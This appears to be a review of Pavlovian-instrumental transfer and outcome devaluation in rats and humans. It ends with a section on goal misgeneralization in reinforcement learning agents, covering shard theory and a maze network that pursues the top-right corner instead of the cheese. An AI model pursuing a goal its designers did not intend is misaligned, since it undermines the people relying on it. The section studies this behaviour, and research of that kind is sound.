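| Doubles the pull of pellets | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 |
| Doubles the pull of all food | 1 → 1 | 2 → 3 |
| Adds 10 to the pull of pellets, whatever they are worth | 1 → 2 | 2 → 2 |

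If the tone still increases pressing on the left lever, the three middle rows are wrong. The top and bottom rows are identical, but only the bottom one describes a drive. The bottom row is plausible, because Zhang and colleagues needed addition to explain how a repulsive salt lever became attractive. So transfer that survives devaluation doesn't by itself show that a cue motivates the rat, but it doesn't rule that out either.

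### Devaluation by illness

Rescorla (1994), in *Transfer of instrumental control mediated by a devalued outcome*, reported three experiments with 16 rats each. A light and a noise signalled when poking the nose into a hole would produce food, with pellets during one cue and sugar solution during the other. Because the rats had to poke to get the food, the cues were not strictly Pavlovian. The rats separately learned to press a lever for one of these foods and pull a chain for the other.

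In earlier work by Colwill and Rescorla, illness had lowered the baseline of one action so far below the other that the effects of the cues were hard to compare. Rescorla therefore also rewarded both actions with polycose for five days, so that the rats would still have a reason to perform them.

In the first experiment, the rats fell ill after eating pellets and after drinking sugar solution. By the end, they drank none of the sugar solution and ate three pellets in total. Each food's cue still increased the action that had earned that food, and no rat responded less during the matching cues than without them. The cue for the other food had little effect on responding.

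The second experiment devalued only one food, and 15 rats completed it. A cue increased responding on the action that shared its food just as much when that food had been devalued. Response rates were modest, plotted on a scale of zero to eight responses a minute. The next day, with both actions available and no cues, the rats made 1.2 responses a minute on the action for the devalued food and 1.7 on the other, a difference just short of statistical significance.

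Those similar baselines make the comparison between cues fair, but they also mean that the illness had barely changed what the rats did. The rats may still have been working for polycose. A cue's effect surviving devaluation is less impressive if devaluation barely affected the action itself.

In the third experiment, Rescorla used four foods so that every cue and every action was paired with one devalued food and one valued food. For some rats, the light signalled pellets and creamer, the lever had earned pellets and polycose, and the chain had earned creamer and sugar solution. Rescorla then devalued the pellets and sugar solution by pairing them with illness, so the light shared only a devalued food with the lever and only a valued food with the chain. The cues increased responding about equally whether the shared food was devalued or valued. Rescorla acknowledged that the design could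 not rule out a general increase in responding, because every cue shared a food with every action.

Peter Holland (2004) also devalued food through illness, but used true Pavlovian cues. His rats showed as much specific transfer after devaluation as before. In *Effects of Motivational Downshifts on Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Rats*, Sommer, Münster and colleagues (2022) give this experiment more weight than Rescorla's, because cues that signal when an action will be rewarded can have different effects from Pavlovian ones. They say the rats' baseline pressing fell significantly, by an amount that depended on how long the rats had trained, while Lingawi and colleagues describe the fall as minimal or absent. The size of the fall matters for the same reason as in Rescorla's second experiment.

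### The stimulus-outcome-response account

Rescorla explained these results as a chain of reminders. The tone reminds the rat of pellets, the thought of pellets reminds it of the lever that used to produce them, and it presses the lever. On this account, the value of the pellets doesn't matter, because food the rat no longer wants can remind it of the lever just as well.

In the second step, rats seem to take what they have learned, that an action produces a particular food, and use it backwards, from food to action. Another possibility is that the thought of food became a trigger for pressing during training. Rescorla had tested this in 1992 by letting rats earn one food in surroundings that made them expect another. If the expected food had become the trigger, a cue for it should later have increased the action. Instead, the cue for the food they had earned increased it.

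Some psychologists doubted that animals could think of a food and then recall the action that produced it, because in training the action always comes before the food. Rescorla replied that an animal looking for food may need to do this.

The results count against the expectancy account, because if the light made rats press by signalling that pellets were available, it would work only when they wanted pellets. The results also count against a proposal that the cue helps the thought of an action bring its food to mind, because being reminded of disgusting food would give the rats no reason to press.

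Value could still matter at the last step of the chain. In one version Rescorla described, the rat performs the action it has been reminded of only if that action has some valued outcome. Both actions in the first two experiments had earned polycose, so the results fit this version equally well. In a related model by Balleine and Ostlund (2007), the memory of the food selects the action, while the food's current value affects whether the cue starts the action and how vigorous the action is. Under this model, devaluation should reduce specific transfer without abolishing it.

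### Filling up on one food

Three studies published in 2022 used satiety instead of illness. Lingawi and colleagues studied general and specific transfer in separate experiments, while Sommer and colleagues studied only specific transfer. In *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, Panayi and Killcross set out to show that satiety on one food would abolish specific transfer. The rats ate for 40 minutes in Sommer and colleagues' experiment and for an hour in the others.

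| Experiment | Rats | Food eaten before the test | Effect of the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingawi and colleagues, general transfer | 8 | None | Cue raised pressing for a different food |
| | 8 | The food the cue predicted | No significant effect |
| | 8 | A food not used in training | No significant effect |
| Lingawi and colleagues, specific transfer | 16 | Both foods, in turn | Cues favoured the matching lever, but much less than in the same rats when hungry |
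| Lingawi and colleagues, specific transfer | 16 | One of the two foods | Both cues favoured the matching lever, the eaten food's cue less strongly |
| Sommer and colleagues | 23 | One of the two foods | Eaten food's cue favoured its own lever; the other cue's preference fell just short of significance |
| Panayi and Killcross, two levers | 16 | One of the two liquids | Eaten food's cue favoured the other lever; the other cue favoured its own |
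| Panayi and Killcross, one lever at a time | 14 | One of the two liquids | Eaten food's cue did not significantly raise pressing on its own lever; the other cue did |

The loss of general transfer is harder to measure than it appears in the table, because the sated rats also pressed far less in silence. Lingawi and colleagues subtracted this baseline, which is fair if a cue adds a fixed number of presses. But if the cue doubles pressing, it adds 12 presses to a baseline of 12 and only 3 to a baseline of 3, and eight rats per group may be too few to detect the smaller effect. The sated rats still visited the food cup more during the cue than during a neutral sound, so they had not forgotten that the cue signalled food, even though it no longer detectably increased their pressing.

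Lingawi and colleagues' third experiment seems to provide the best evidence for a cue effect that doesn't depend on the food's value. The rats' baseline pressing decreased mainly on the lever for the food they had just eaten, so their pressing was sensitive to that food's value, yet the cue for that food still biased pressing toward that lever.

Panayi and Killcross think unequal baselines may have produced this result. In the published graph, the cue for the eaten food did not increase pressing on the lever for that food. The apparent preference came mostly from less pressing on the other lever, which had a higher baseline. Suppose a rat presses the devalued lever twice a minute in silence and the other lever eight times. When the tone comes on, the rat spends half its time at the food cup, so its rates fall to one and four. The changes are −1 and −4, which gives a specific transfer score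 of 3, although the tone did not increase pressing on either lever.

To avoid this problem, Panayi and Killcross let the rats press without reward for ten minutes before playing any cue. The rats at first pressed the lever for the eaten food less, which confirmed the devaluation, but by the end they pressed both levers at similarly low rates. When both levers were present, the cue for the eaten food then led rats to press the lever for the other food. This reversal is easy to over-interpret, because a rat that wants to press something but dislikes one lever's food will choose the other lever anyway.

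The experiment with one lever at a time removes that choice. Panayi and Killcross began with 16 rats but excluded two that responded more than four times as much to one cue as to the others. When only the devalued lever was available, the cue for the other food raised pressing above baseline, while the cue for the devalued food had no significant effect. The rats were therefore still willing to press that lever, so dislike of it cannot explain why the cue for the devalued food failed to raise pressing.

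Sommer and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss than Lingawi and colleagues', because Sommer's rats did press the devalued lever more during its own cue than in silence. The studies also used different foods. Panayi and Killcross devalued one of two flavoured liquids, while the other two studies used pellets and sugar solution. Satiety on one food seems to weaken specific transfer, and whether it eliminates the transfer may depend on details such as the foods used.

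### Whether a meal dulls the memory of the food

Panayi and Killcross argue that their rats' cue failed because the rats had spent an hour tasting the same food, not because the food had lost value. They rule out lost value because specific transfer persists both when illness has lowered a food's value and after a general loss of hunger. Repeated exposure to a stimulus weakens the response to it, which is called habituation, and can make the stimulus harder to call to mind for a while. After a rat has drunk lemon-flavoured sugar solution for an hour, the tone may no longer remind it of lemon, which would break the chain of reminders at its first step.

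Some evidence fits this idea. Eating their fill of one food can change rats' choices between actions for two hours, or for up to five if they are tested where they ate, which suggests that memory is involved as well as a full stomach. Lingawi and colleagues gave rats both foods, alternating them every 15 minutes. Switching foods should interrupt habituation, and specific transfer survived, though it was much reduced.

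Panayi and Killcross's rats visited the food cup about equally often during all the cues, including the one for the food they had just drunk, so they evidently still expected something in the cup. For habituation to explain the results, it would have had to make the rats less certain which food was coming without weakening their expectation of food in general.

The argument by elimination also assumes that illness and satiety devalue a food equally well during the lever test. They may not, because an aversion might fail to carry over to that test, as happened in Garrett and colleagues' simulation, whereas fullness does carry over. Lingawi and colleagues also note that satiety lowered baseline pressing much more than illness had in Holland's experiment. If illness often fails to devalue the food at the lever, then specific transfer may depend on value after all, and the expectancy account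 would predict Panayi and Killcross's results.

They acknowledge that they did not manipulate habituation separately from satiety, and suggest giving the rat a brief taste of something new after its meal. This should make the memory of the eaten food easier to recall again without making the rat want that food. Specific transfer should then return if habituation had removed it, but not if loss of value had. Another suggestion is to change a food's value with a drug that creates a need for a particular nutrient, which involves neither illness nor an hour of tasting.

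### Which effect is the better candidate for a drive

When specific transfer survives devaluation, the cue may only be priming a response, making an action more likely by bringing it to mind. This explanation does not fit general transfer well, because the action never earned the cue's food. General transfer also weakens when the rat is full, as a motivational effect should. It is therefore the better candidate for a cue-triggered drive, although the cue could produce the same pattern by raising the rat's estimate of how rich in reward the situation is.

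Holland's 2004 experiment complicates this, because general transfer persisted even after illness had devalued the food the cue predicted. *Triggering Avoidance* describes one interpretation, in which devaluation changes what the animal knows about a particular food but not the cue's motivating influence. Lingawi and colleagues suspect instead that the aversion was too weak to eliminate the transfer.

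Their own third group suggests a simpler explanation. Those rats lost general transfer after filling up on a food unrelated to the cue, so hunger was the important factor. Holland's rats had learned to dislike one food but were presumably still hungry. On this reading, general transfer is a push towards activity, or towards food of any kind, and depends little on the value of the predicted food. Devaluing one food would then be a poor way to test for it.

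The value of the predicted food may also have an effect that these experiments were unlikely to detect. In *Flexible control of Pavlovian-instrumental transfer based on expected reward value* (Marshall, Halbout and colleagues, 2023), 26 rats pressed a lever for pellets and separately learned that 30-second sounds ended with free pellets. For nine rats, one sound predicted one pellet and another predicted three. For eight rats, both sounds predicted three pellets, and for the remaining nine rats, one sound predicted three pellets and the other predicted nine. In the transfer test, the one-pellet sound increased pressing, while the sounds for three or nine pellets reduced it and sent rats to the food cup. In a second experiment, devaluing the food disrupted this suppression.

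Marshall and colleagues think a rat that expects valuable food at any moment holds back from pressing so that it can collect the food. Earlier devaluation studies mostly used cues during which food came at long, irregular intervals, and this keeps the suppression small. But if there is some suppression, devaluation could weaken both it and the cue's motivating effect without changing how much the cue raises pressing overall. Suppose a cue adds 6 presses a minute through motivation and removes 3 through suppression, for a net rise of 3. If devaluation halves the motivation and abolishes the suppression, the net rise is still 3. This problem is more serious for general than for specific transfer, because suppression should affect both levers and largely cancel out when the experimenter compares them.

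Specific effects of cues may also be motivational. In *Reinforcer-specificity of appetitive and consummatory behavior of rats after Pavlovian conditioning*, Galarce, Crombag and Holland trained rats with one cue for sugar solution and another for maltodextrin, a starch-based sugar. When the rats were later full, each cue made them consume more of its own food but not of the other. Both foods came in the same form and required similar movements, so priming a stored movement should have increased consumption of both. The result looks more like the bottom row of the table of predictions, in which a cue makes one particular food more attractive even when the rat has little use for it. Another possible explanation is that rats drink more readily when a liquid tastes as they expected.

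## Whether the cue works by changing expectations: the human experiments

The hardest tests of the expectancy account have been in people, because they can report what they expect and an experimenter can change their expectations with a sentence. Nearly all of these tests concern specific transfer.

### The expectancy account as a formula

Suppose a pattern on a screen has always come before popcorn, and pressing the left key has earned popcorn. On the expectancy account, a person who sees the pattern takes it as a sign that popcorn is available, and infers that the left key will probably earn it while the pattern is showing. They then consider both that chance and how much they want popcorn. Mahlberg, Seabrooke and colleagues favoured this account in their 2021 review of the human experiments, *Human appetitive Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*.

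The choice between two actions can be written as a formula, with an extra term for anything else the cue might do:

log-odds of action 1 over action 2 = b × [p(O1 | A1, cue) × v(O1) − p(O2 | A2, cue) × v(O2)] + d(cue)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing action 1. Zero means both actions are equally likely, 1.2 means choosing action 1 about 77% of the time, and −2 means choosing it about 12% of the time. A1 is action 1 and O1 is the outcome it earns. p(O1 | A1, cue) is the person's estimate of the chance that action 1 will earn O1 while the cue is present, v is what an outcome is worth to them, and b is how strongly expected value affects the choice. d(cue) is whatever the cue adds to the log-odds other than by changing the person's beliefs or values.

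To find the cue's effect, subtract the log-odds during a neutral cue, for which d is zero. If the cue for O1 raises the estimate for action 1 by Δ1 and lowers the estimate for action 2 by Δ2, most of the terms cancel:

cue effect = b × [Δ1 × v(O1) + Δ2 × v(O2)] + d(cue)

If the cue changes only the estimate for action 1, then Δ2 is zero and the effect through belief is b × Δ1 × v(O1). This effect shrinks as O1 loses value and disappears when O1 is worth nothing. It reverses when O1 has negative value, because a sign that an action will deliver something disgusting is a reason to avoid that action. The term d(cue) does not contain v, so devaluation does not change it.

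However, people may believe that only one outcome is available at a time. A cue for popcorn then also signals that there is no chocolate, which makes the chocolate key less attractive even to someone who is sick of popcorn. The table shows how much this matters, with entries given as changes in log-odds. It uses invented numbers, with b set to 0.4, both outcomes worth 10 before devaluation, and each estimate at 0.5 during the neutral cue.

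| What the cue for O1 does | O1 worth 10 | O1 worth 0 | O1 worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the estimate for action 1 to 0.8 | +1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Also lowers the estimate for action 2 to 0.2 | +2.4 | +1.2 | 0 |
| Changes no estimate, but d(cue) is 1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |

When O1 is worth nothing, the bottom two rows are the same, so transfer that survives devaluation can still come entirely from belief. The experimenter can separate the two by making O1 unpleasant, or by devaluing both outcomes, which removes everything except d(cue).

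A positive d(cue) would not establish a drive either, since it could come from a stored response. A drive that multiplied the pull of popcorn would not show up in d(cue), because its effect would vanish along with the popcorn's value.

### Cue effects that survived devaluation

Hogarth and Chase (2011) trained smokers to press one key for cigarettes and another for chocolate. Seeing a picture of either reward made people favour its key. Smoking a cigarette beforehand, or reading health warnings, made people choose cigarettes less often overall but did not weaken the pictures' effect. Watson, Wiers and colleagues (2018) review this experiment and their own 2014 experiment in *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming*. In the 2014 experiment, people learned to press keys for chocolate Smarties and popcorn, learned which abstract patterns signalled each, and then ate one of the two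 until they were full. They pressed less for the food they had eaten when no pattern was on the screen, but when a pattern appeared they pressed more for the food it signalled, whether or not they still wanted it.

Watson and colleagues explain these results by a chain of reminders like Rescorla's. But they also mention that the experimenters in all these studies gave people an unusual instruction, that only one reward was available on each trial, without saying which. Watson and colleagues suspect that this encouraged people to try both keys and so made the cue more likely to influence them. The instruction also puts the experiments in the middle row of the table, where belief alone would sustain transfer after the outcome had lost its value.

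The devaluation may also have been too weak. Eder and Dignath (2015), in *Cue-elicited food seeking is eliminated with aversive outcomes following outcome devaluation*, point out that the smokers who had just smoked still made more than 40% of their responses for tobacco. Smokers know they will want another cigarette later.

In *Triggering Avoidance*, 38 people played a space game in which moving a joystick one way blocked one loud noise and moving it the other way blocked another. Then, with the joystick disabled, they learned that different space scenes signalled the first noise, the second, a third or none. In the transfer test, which had no noises, people favoured the movement that had blocked the noise the scene signalled. They still favoured it when the experimenters removed the headsets, so that no noise could reach them, and repeated the test. After further joystick practice, three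 times as much as before, the preference grew from 7 to 16 percentage points, and it was 17 points with the headsets off.

Someone without a headset has no reason to expect a noise, so both products in the formula should be zero and only d(cue) should remain. In principle, this is better evidence against the expectancy account than the food experiments provide. However, when a choice has no consequences, a very slight preference is enough to decide it. These people were still playing a game in which the joystick fended off attacks, and they lost nothing by playing along.

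The same experiment measured general transfer by how hard people squeezed the joystick. They squeezed harder during the scene paired with the third noise than during the safe scene, with or without headsets. No movement had blocked the third noise, so a stored response to it probably doesn't explain the harder squeezing, and people had little reason to expect the noise. This result is the closest the human experiments come to showing a cue-triggered drive. But people may have relaxed during the safe scene rather than tensed during the other, and the researchers acknowledge that they never checked whether removing the headsets had worked as a devaluation.

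The evidence on general transfer with food is unclear, and papers disagree even about what one experiment found. In their review, Watson and colleagues cite their 2014 experiment as evidence that general transfer weakens when people do not want the food, but *Triggering Avoidance* says the experiment found no such effect.

### Crisps, popcorn and cloves

In *Evidence of a goal-directed process in human Pavlovian-instrumental transfer* (2017), Seabrooke, Le Pelley and colleagues used a much stronger devaluation. In their first experiment, 60 people learned which of two keys earned points towards crisps and which towards popcorn. They then tasted both foods, one of which the experimenters had brushed heavily with a paste of ground cloves and olive oil. Afterwards, participants' ratings of the two foods differed by about 5 points on a 1-to-7 scale. In the transfer test, participants chose a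 key after seeing a picture of crisps, a picture of popcorn or a grey rectangle. The experimenters told them they would have to eat everything they earned, although nobody did.

Ten people failed a check on what the keys earned or the pictures meant. Among the other 50, the picture of the good food raised choices of its key by 19 percentage points compared with the rectangle, and the picture of the spoiled food raised choices of its key by 13 points. The difference between the two effects was not significant, and the Bayes factor was 5 to 1 in favour of no difference, so by the usual standard the disgusting taste did not weaken transfer.

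Seabrooke and colleagues doubted that standard. The published differences imply that people chose the key for the good food about 74% of the time with the rectangle, 93% with the picture of the good food and 61% with the picture of the spoiled food. Choices of the good food could therefore rise by at most 26 points from the 74% baseline but could fall by as many as 74. In log-odds, the good food's picture shifted choices toward the good food by about 1.6, while the spoiled food's picture shifted them toward the spoiled food by only about 0.6. This calculation is rough because it uses group averages, but it shows that equal changes in percentages need not mean equal influence.

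People also still preferred the good food's key when they saw a picture of the spoiled food, but less strongly. This is what we would expect if the picture mainly made them think the good food was unlikely. Training had encouraged that belief, because only one of the two foods was available on each trial and the wrong key earned nothing.

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that people chose the spoiled food when they saw it because they would rather earn something than nothing. That is hard to reconcile with having to eat the food, unless people doubted that they would really have to.

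The second experiment removed the uneven baseline. Each key earned two foods, and the experimenters spoiled one food from each pair, so neither key was better overall. Every test trial showed two pictures, one of a good food from one key and one of a spoiled food from the other. The 26 people in the analysis strongly favoured the key for the good food, choosing a given key 74 percentage points more often when its good food was showing than when its spoiled food was. If each picture simply triggered presses of the key that had earned the food, the effects of the two pictures should have cancelled out.

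Participants might have paid more attention to pictures of good food. The third experiment tested this by having both keys earn the same good food, while each also earned a food of its own that the experimenters later spoiled. Every trial showed the good food beside one of the spoiled ones. Attention to the good food would favour neither key, since both had earned it. If the pictures worked through a chain of reminders, people would favour the key that had earned both foods on the screen. The expectancy account predicts that they would avoid that key, because it might now deliver the spoiled food. The 26 people analysed did avoid it, choosing a given key 51 percentage points less often when its spoiled food was showing than when the other key's was.

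The formula predicts this reversal when an outcome has negative value. The result shows that value outweighed any direct effect of the pictures, but it doesn't rule one out. Seabrooke and colleagues note that the result would also fit a model like Balleine and Ostlund's, which doesn't involve estimating what is available. In that model, the thought of a food activates a response, and the food's present value can inhibit it. The shared good food would encourage pressing both keys equally, and the spoiled food would inhibit pressing one of them.

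### One picture at a time

Watson and colleagues objected that showing two foods together prompts people to choose deliberately, which may override a more automatic process that controls ordinary transfer. Seabrooke, Hogarth and colleagues answered this objection in *Goal-directed control in Pavlovian-instrumental transfer* (2019) by keeping the balanced keys but showing one cue at a time. Forty people learned that each key earned two foods and that each of four coloured rectangles signalled one of the foods. The experimenters then spoiled one food from each key with the clove paste, and people pressed the keys freely while the colours appeared one at a time for six seconds each.

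Colours for good foods made people favour the matching key, with an effect of 0.63 standard deviations for each colour. Colours for spoiled foods produced no detectable preference, and the Bayes factor favoured no preference by about 3.4 to 1. The difference between good and spoiled foods was significant, which matters more than one effect being significant and the other not. People also pressed less in total during the colours for spoiled foods than when no colour was showing.

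This is the best single test of specific transfer in people, and its result favours the expectancy account. But if the spoiled foods were worth less than nothing, the formula predicts that people would avoid the matching key, as they did in the third experiment. Their lack of preference here could mean that they treated those foods as worthless but harmless, or that avoidance and a small direct effect cancelled each other out.

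### Lemonade that people had to drink

Eder and Dignath varied how bad a spoiled outcome was without changing its taste. People learned that pictures of spices signalled a yellow lemonade, a red lemonade or a storage can, and that each of two keys poured one of the lemonades. After a first transfer test, the experimenters added a foul-tasting substance to one lemonade, let people taste it, and ran a second test. In one experiment, people had to drink the lemonade they had earned, once halfway through each test and again at the end. In the other, they were to take it home in bottles. The table shows how many more times people pressed for a lemonade during its own cues than during the cues for the storage can.

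| When people were to drink the lemonade | Which lemonade | Extra presses before spoiling | Extra presses after spoiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the experiment (23 people) | The one spoiled | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| | The other | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| At home (26 people) | The one spoiled | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| | The other | 7.5 | 3.9 |

A bottle of foul lemonade has roughly no value to someone who can pour it down the sink, but a cup they have to drink has negative value. The results look like the middle row of the table of predictions, in which transfer survives the loss of value and disappears only once the outcome is unpleasant. This contrast is less secure than it looks, because the 3.7 extra presses for the spoiled lemonade in the second experiment were significant only on a one-sided test, and Eder and Dignath did not compare the two experiments statistically.

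In both experiments, people pressed for the spoiled lemonade about 3.2 times during the neutral cues, but only in the first did the lemonade's own cues fail to raise this. This counts against the objection that people in the first experiment pressed too little for their pressing to vary. Watson and colleagues object that it was not really an extinction test because people tasted the drink halfway through. That cannot explain the result in the first half, before anyone had drunk what they had earned in that test, when people pressed 4.6 times during the spoiled lemonade's cues and 4.2 times during the neutral ones.

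Eder and Dignath's instructions pose a more serious difficulty for the expectancy account. They told people that the pictures had no bearing on how much lemonade they would earn. People who believed this had no reason to change their estimates, yet the pictures affected their responses even before the spoiling. People may have ignored the instruction. Eder and Dignath also suggest that people may follow a rule such as "if this spice belongs to the yellow drink, press the yellow key", and drop it once the yellow drink is disgusting. Such a rule would depend on the drink's value but not on any estimate of what is available.

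### How strong the devaluation has to be

Eder and Dignath think that transfer survives mainly when devaluation is weak. They cite their own results and Allman and colleagues' experiment with make-believe currencies, in which declaring one currency worthless eliminated specific transfer for it. The clove experiments don't fit this explanation well, because a very strong devaluation left transfer intact when the baseline was uneven.

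In *Affect-driven impulsivity impairs human action control and selection*, Hinojosa-Aguayo and González found that a mild devaluation can also be enough to reduce transfer. In each of two experiments, 48 young women tilted a picture of a vending machine left or right to collect imaginary snacks for poor children's birthday parties. The machine lit up in colours that signalled one of the two snacks they could win by tilting, a third snack, or an empty machine. To devalue a snack, the experimenters showed it for about ten seconds with two cockroaches running over it. In the second experiment, they did this before the transfer test. Colours for the snack that hadn't been devalued still made the women favour the tilt that earned it. For the devalued snack, the effect was smaller and not significant. The difference between the two effects was only just significant (p = .040).

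By the end, the women's pleasantness ratings for the devalued snack had fallen only from 4.5 to 4.1 on a seven-point scale. Perhaps they minded giving children a snack that cockroaches had touched more than they minded the thought of eating that kind of snack themselves. In any case, neither the taste of a food nor ratings of it reliably show how much someone values it during the test.

Hinojosa-Aguayo and González also measured negative urgency, the tendency to act rashly when upset. In the first experiment, women with higher negative urgency showed slightly less transfer (a correlation of −0.26), though one might expect them to show more if transfer were an automatic impulse. Devaluation also affected their choices less (−0.29). Women who adjusted more to devaluation showed more specific transfer (0.52). In the second experiment, devaluation changed transfer less in those with high negative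 urgency (−0.38). These correlations fit the idea that transfer and adjustment to devaluation both involve working out what to do. They would also arise if some of the women were paying less attention, since that would weaken both effects.

The experiment provides little evidence about general transfer, even though devaluation did not significantly change it. The third snack was never the one with cockroaches, so there was no obvious reason for its colour to lose its effect. That colour also did not raise responding above the level before it appeared. General transfer consisted of a drop in responding when the machine was empty, which would happen if people simply expected nothing from an empty machine.

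### Changing what people believe

Devaluation changes v in the formula, but experimenters can test the expectancy account more directly by trying to change p and leave v alone. Watson and colleagues describe studies in which telling people what a cue did or did not signal weakened specific transfer, and sometimes reversed it. In one, people learned that a beer cue now signalled the availability of chocolate, and they then pressed more for chocolate when they saw the beer cue. It is hard to see why a reminder of beer, or a craving for it, would make people press more for chocolate.

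Removing the outcome has given less consistent results. In several experiments that Watson and colleagues review, people repeatedly saw a cue with nothing after it. They said they no longer expected the outcome to follow, but the cue still made them press for it. They may have expected nothing to arrive on its own and still thought the cue indicated which key was working, so these results don't establish that the cue's effect is separate from belief.

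A 2025 study, *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer (PIT), instrumental outcome devaluation*, found that extinction did weaken the effect. In the study, 56 people saw pairs of cues, one of which had previously appeared without its outcome. They responded an average of 16.3 times for the intact cue's outcome and 10.3 times for the extinguished cue's outcome, compared with 13.8 before the pair appeared. The researchers regard this as compatible with a controlled process. But extinction could also have made the cue less likely to remind people of its outcome, and Watson and colleagues' objection to showing two cues together applies here too.

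Some procedures that researchers call devaluation change people's beliefs about whether they can earn an outcome, rather than its value. In *Measuring cue-elicited responding in the context of gaming and online shopping* (2025), a message halfway through the test tells gamers that they have reached the maximum number of points and cannot earn any more. The points they already have are worth as much as before, but p is now zero. Removing a headset does much the same thing. On the expectancy account, the cue for points should no longer draw people to the key that earned them, but it may still draw them away from the other key.

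People's ability to describe what they learned provides weaker evidence. Several studies have found specific transfer only in people who can say which cue and which key went with which outcome, and Seabrooke and colleagues excluded anyone who could not do this in their 2017 experiments. The expectancy account requires transfer to depend on this knowledge. But as Watson and colleagues point out, the finding is only a correlation, and someone who was not paying attention might also fail to form an automatic link.

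### A direct effect in people who are trying to do something else

Good evidence shows that outcomes can trigger responses in people, even if this does not explain most transfer. Watson and colleagues describe an experiment by Elsner and Hommel (2001) in which one key always produced a high tone and another a low tone. Later, people had to press a key whenever they heard a tone. Those told to press the key that had produced the tone were faster than those told to press the other key. The tones had no value, and the instructions made clear which key was correct, so neither expectations of reward nor a misunderstanding of the task explains the difference.

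In the formula, this would be a small positive d(cue), and it is a stored response, not a drive. It slowed people down, but most still chose as they had been told. In the 2017 experiments, Seabrooke and colleagues' participants saw the pictures for three seconds before they could choose, which is plenty of time to overrule such a response. It would be useful to repeat the third experiment with a half-second deadline. If people then pressed the key for the spoiled food, and avoided it only when they had longer, both accounts would be right about different moments of the same choice.

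### Whether rats could reason this way

The expectancy account does not require language. A rat needs to know which food a tone signals, which lever earned that food and what the food is now worth, and rats have shown in other tests that they can learn each of these. It is less clear whether they combine all three when the tone comes on. In Rescorla's experiment with four foods, rats responded about equally whether the food shared by the cue and the action was valued or devalued, whereas people in Seabrooke and colleagues' similar second experiment strongly favoured the valued one.

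Seabrooke and colleagues offer several explanations. Rats and people may differ, or Rescorla's rats may still have wanted the devalued foods a little. The complicated training may also have confused the rats, so that they learned that the cues and actions led to food but not which food each one led to. The later satiety experiments do not settle the matter, because the results of Lingawi and colleagues conflict with those of *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*.

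Seabrooke and colleagues propose repeating the third experiment with rats. In that experiment, both actions earn one good food, and each also earns a food that later becomes disgusting. If a rat avoided the lever for the disgusting food when that food's cue came on, it would be using the food's present value, as people did. If it pressed that lever more, expectation could not easily explain why, but the experimenter would still have to find out whether the cue had reminded the rat of the lever or made it want the food.

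## Goals switched on by cues in trained reinforcement learning agents

Artificial agents can also pursue different goals in different surroundings. Researchers have measured this in maze-running programs and in a language model, and shard theory is one explanation for why training might produce it.

### Shard theory and the single-goal alternative

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain human values. They think values are "shards", influences on decisions that reinforcement forms and particular contexts activate, according to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research institute where Turner worked. Suppose a person tells a joke and a friend smiles. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to see the friend or tell the joke. Those thoughts then come more readily in similar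 situations, and the person has acquired a friendship shard.

*Shard theory is it true for humans* describes another of their examples, a baby who enjoys juice. Grabbing the pouch, moving around to find it and working out where it might be all help the baby get juice, so reinforcement strengthens all three. The same might happen in AI systems, since developers train many of them by reinforcement too. A program that earned reward by reaching cheese in the corner of a maze might acquire one shard that pulls it towards cheese and another that pulls it towards corners.

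An agent could instead have a single goal. The introduction to Pope's interview on the podcast AXRP (2023) contrasts "ruthless coherent utility optimization" with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". A coherent utility optimizer gives every possible result a fixed score and always tries to get the highest total. It may turn left at one junction and right at another, but only because the cues there lead it to expect different results, while what it wants stays the same.

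These two kinds of agent can be hard to tell apart, because a fixed set of scores can also produce behaviour that changes with context. Suppose an agent gives cheese a score of 10 and the corner a score of 8, and values each option at its score minus 10% for every step of travel, compounded. If the cheese is 3 steps away and the corner 8, the cheese is worth 7.3 and the corner 3.4, so the agent goes to the cheese. If the cheese is instead 12 steps away, it is worth only 2.8, and the agent goes to the corner. An observer might conclude that nearby cheese switches on a desire for cheese, although the scores never changed.

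Shard theory also leaves open how a shard works. The shard is a stored response if seeing a juice pouch just makes the baby grab it, but it is closer to a cue-triggered drive if seeing the pouch makes the baby try to get juice by any available means, including ones that have never produced juice before. Pope and Turner's example could include both, and they did not give a mathematical definition that would settle which of the two a shard is.

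Shard theory is hard to test in people because their shards would depend on a history of rewards that nobody has recorded. With an artificial agent, researchers know what the training rewarded and can compare that with what the agent later pursues.

### A maze network that sometimes ignores the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined a neural network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in 100,000 random mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five squares. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues something its designers did not intend.

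Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes in which the route to the cheese and the route to the corner split at some square. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the split to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese. The larger any of these distances, the less likely the network was to go for the cheese.

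The distance between the cheese and the corner contributed most to the accuracy, which was only 75.9% with the other two measurements alone. This fits shard theory, since cheese near the corner resembles the situations in which the network had received reward. But the network might also be worse at detecting cheese in places where it had never appeared during training. In that case, distance would affect how well the network detects the cheese, not how strongly it pursues cheese it has detected.

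The number of steps to the cheese could matter to an agent with fixed scores, as in the example above, but the straight-line distance should not, because the agent cannot walk through walls. Mini and colleagues take the effect of straight-line distance as a sign that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of cheese.

The evidence for this is weak. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese lowered the model's accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and this distance was closely correlated with the number of steps (0.89). The researchers also fitted the model to 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes. More steps to the cheese made all 13 less likely to pursue it, but the straight-line distance had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

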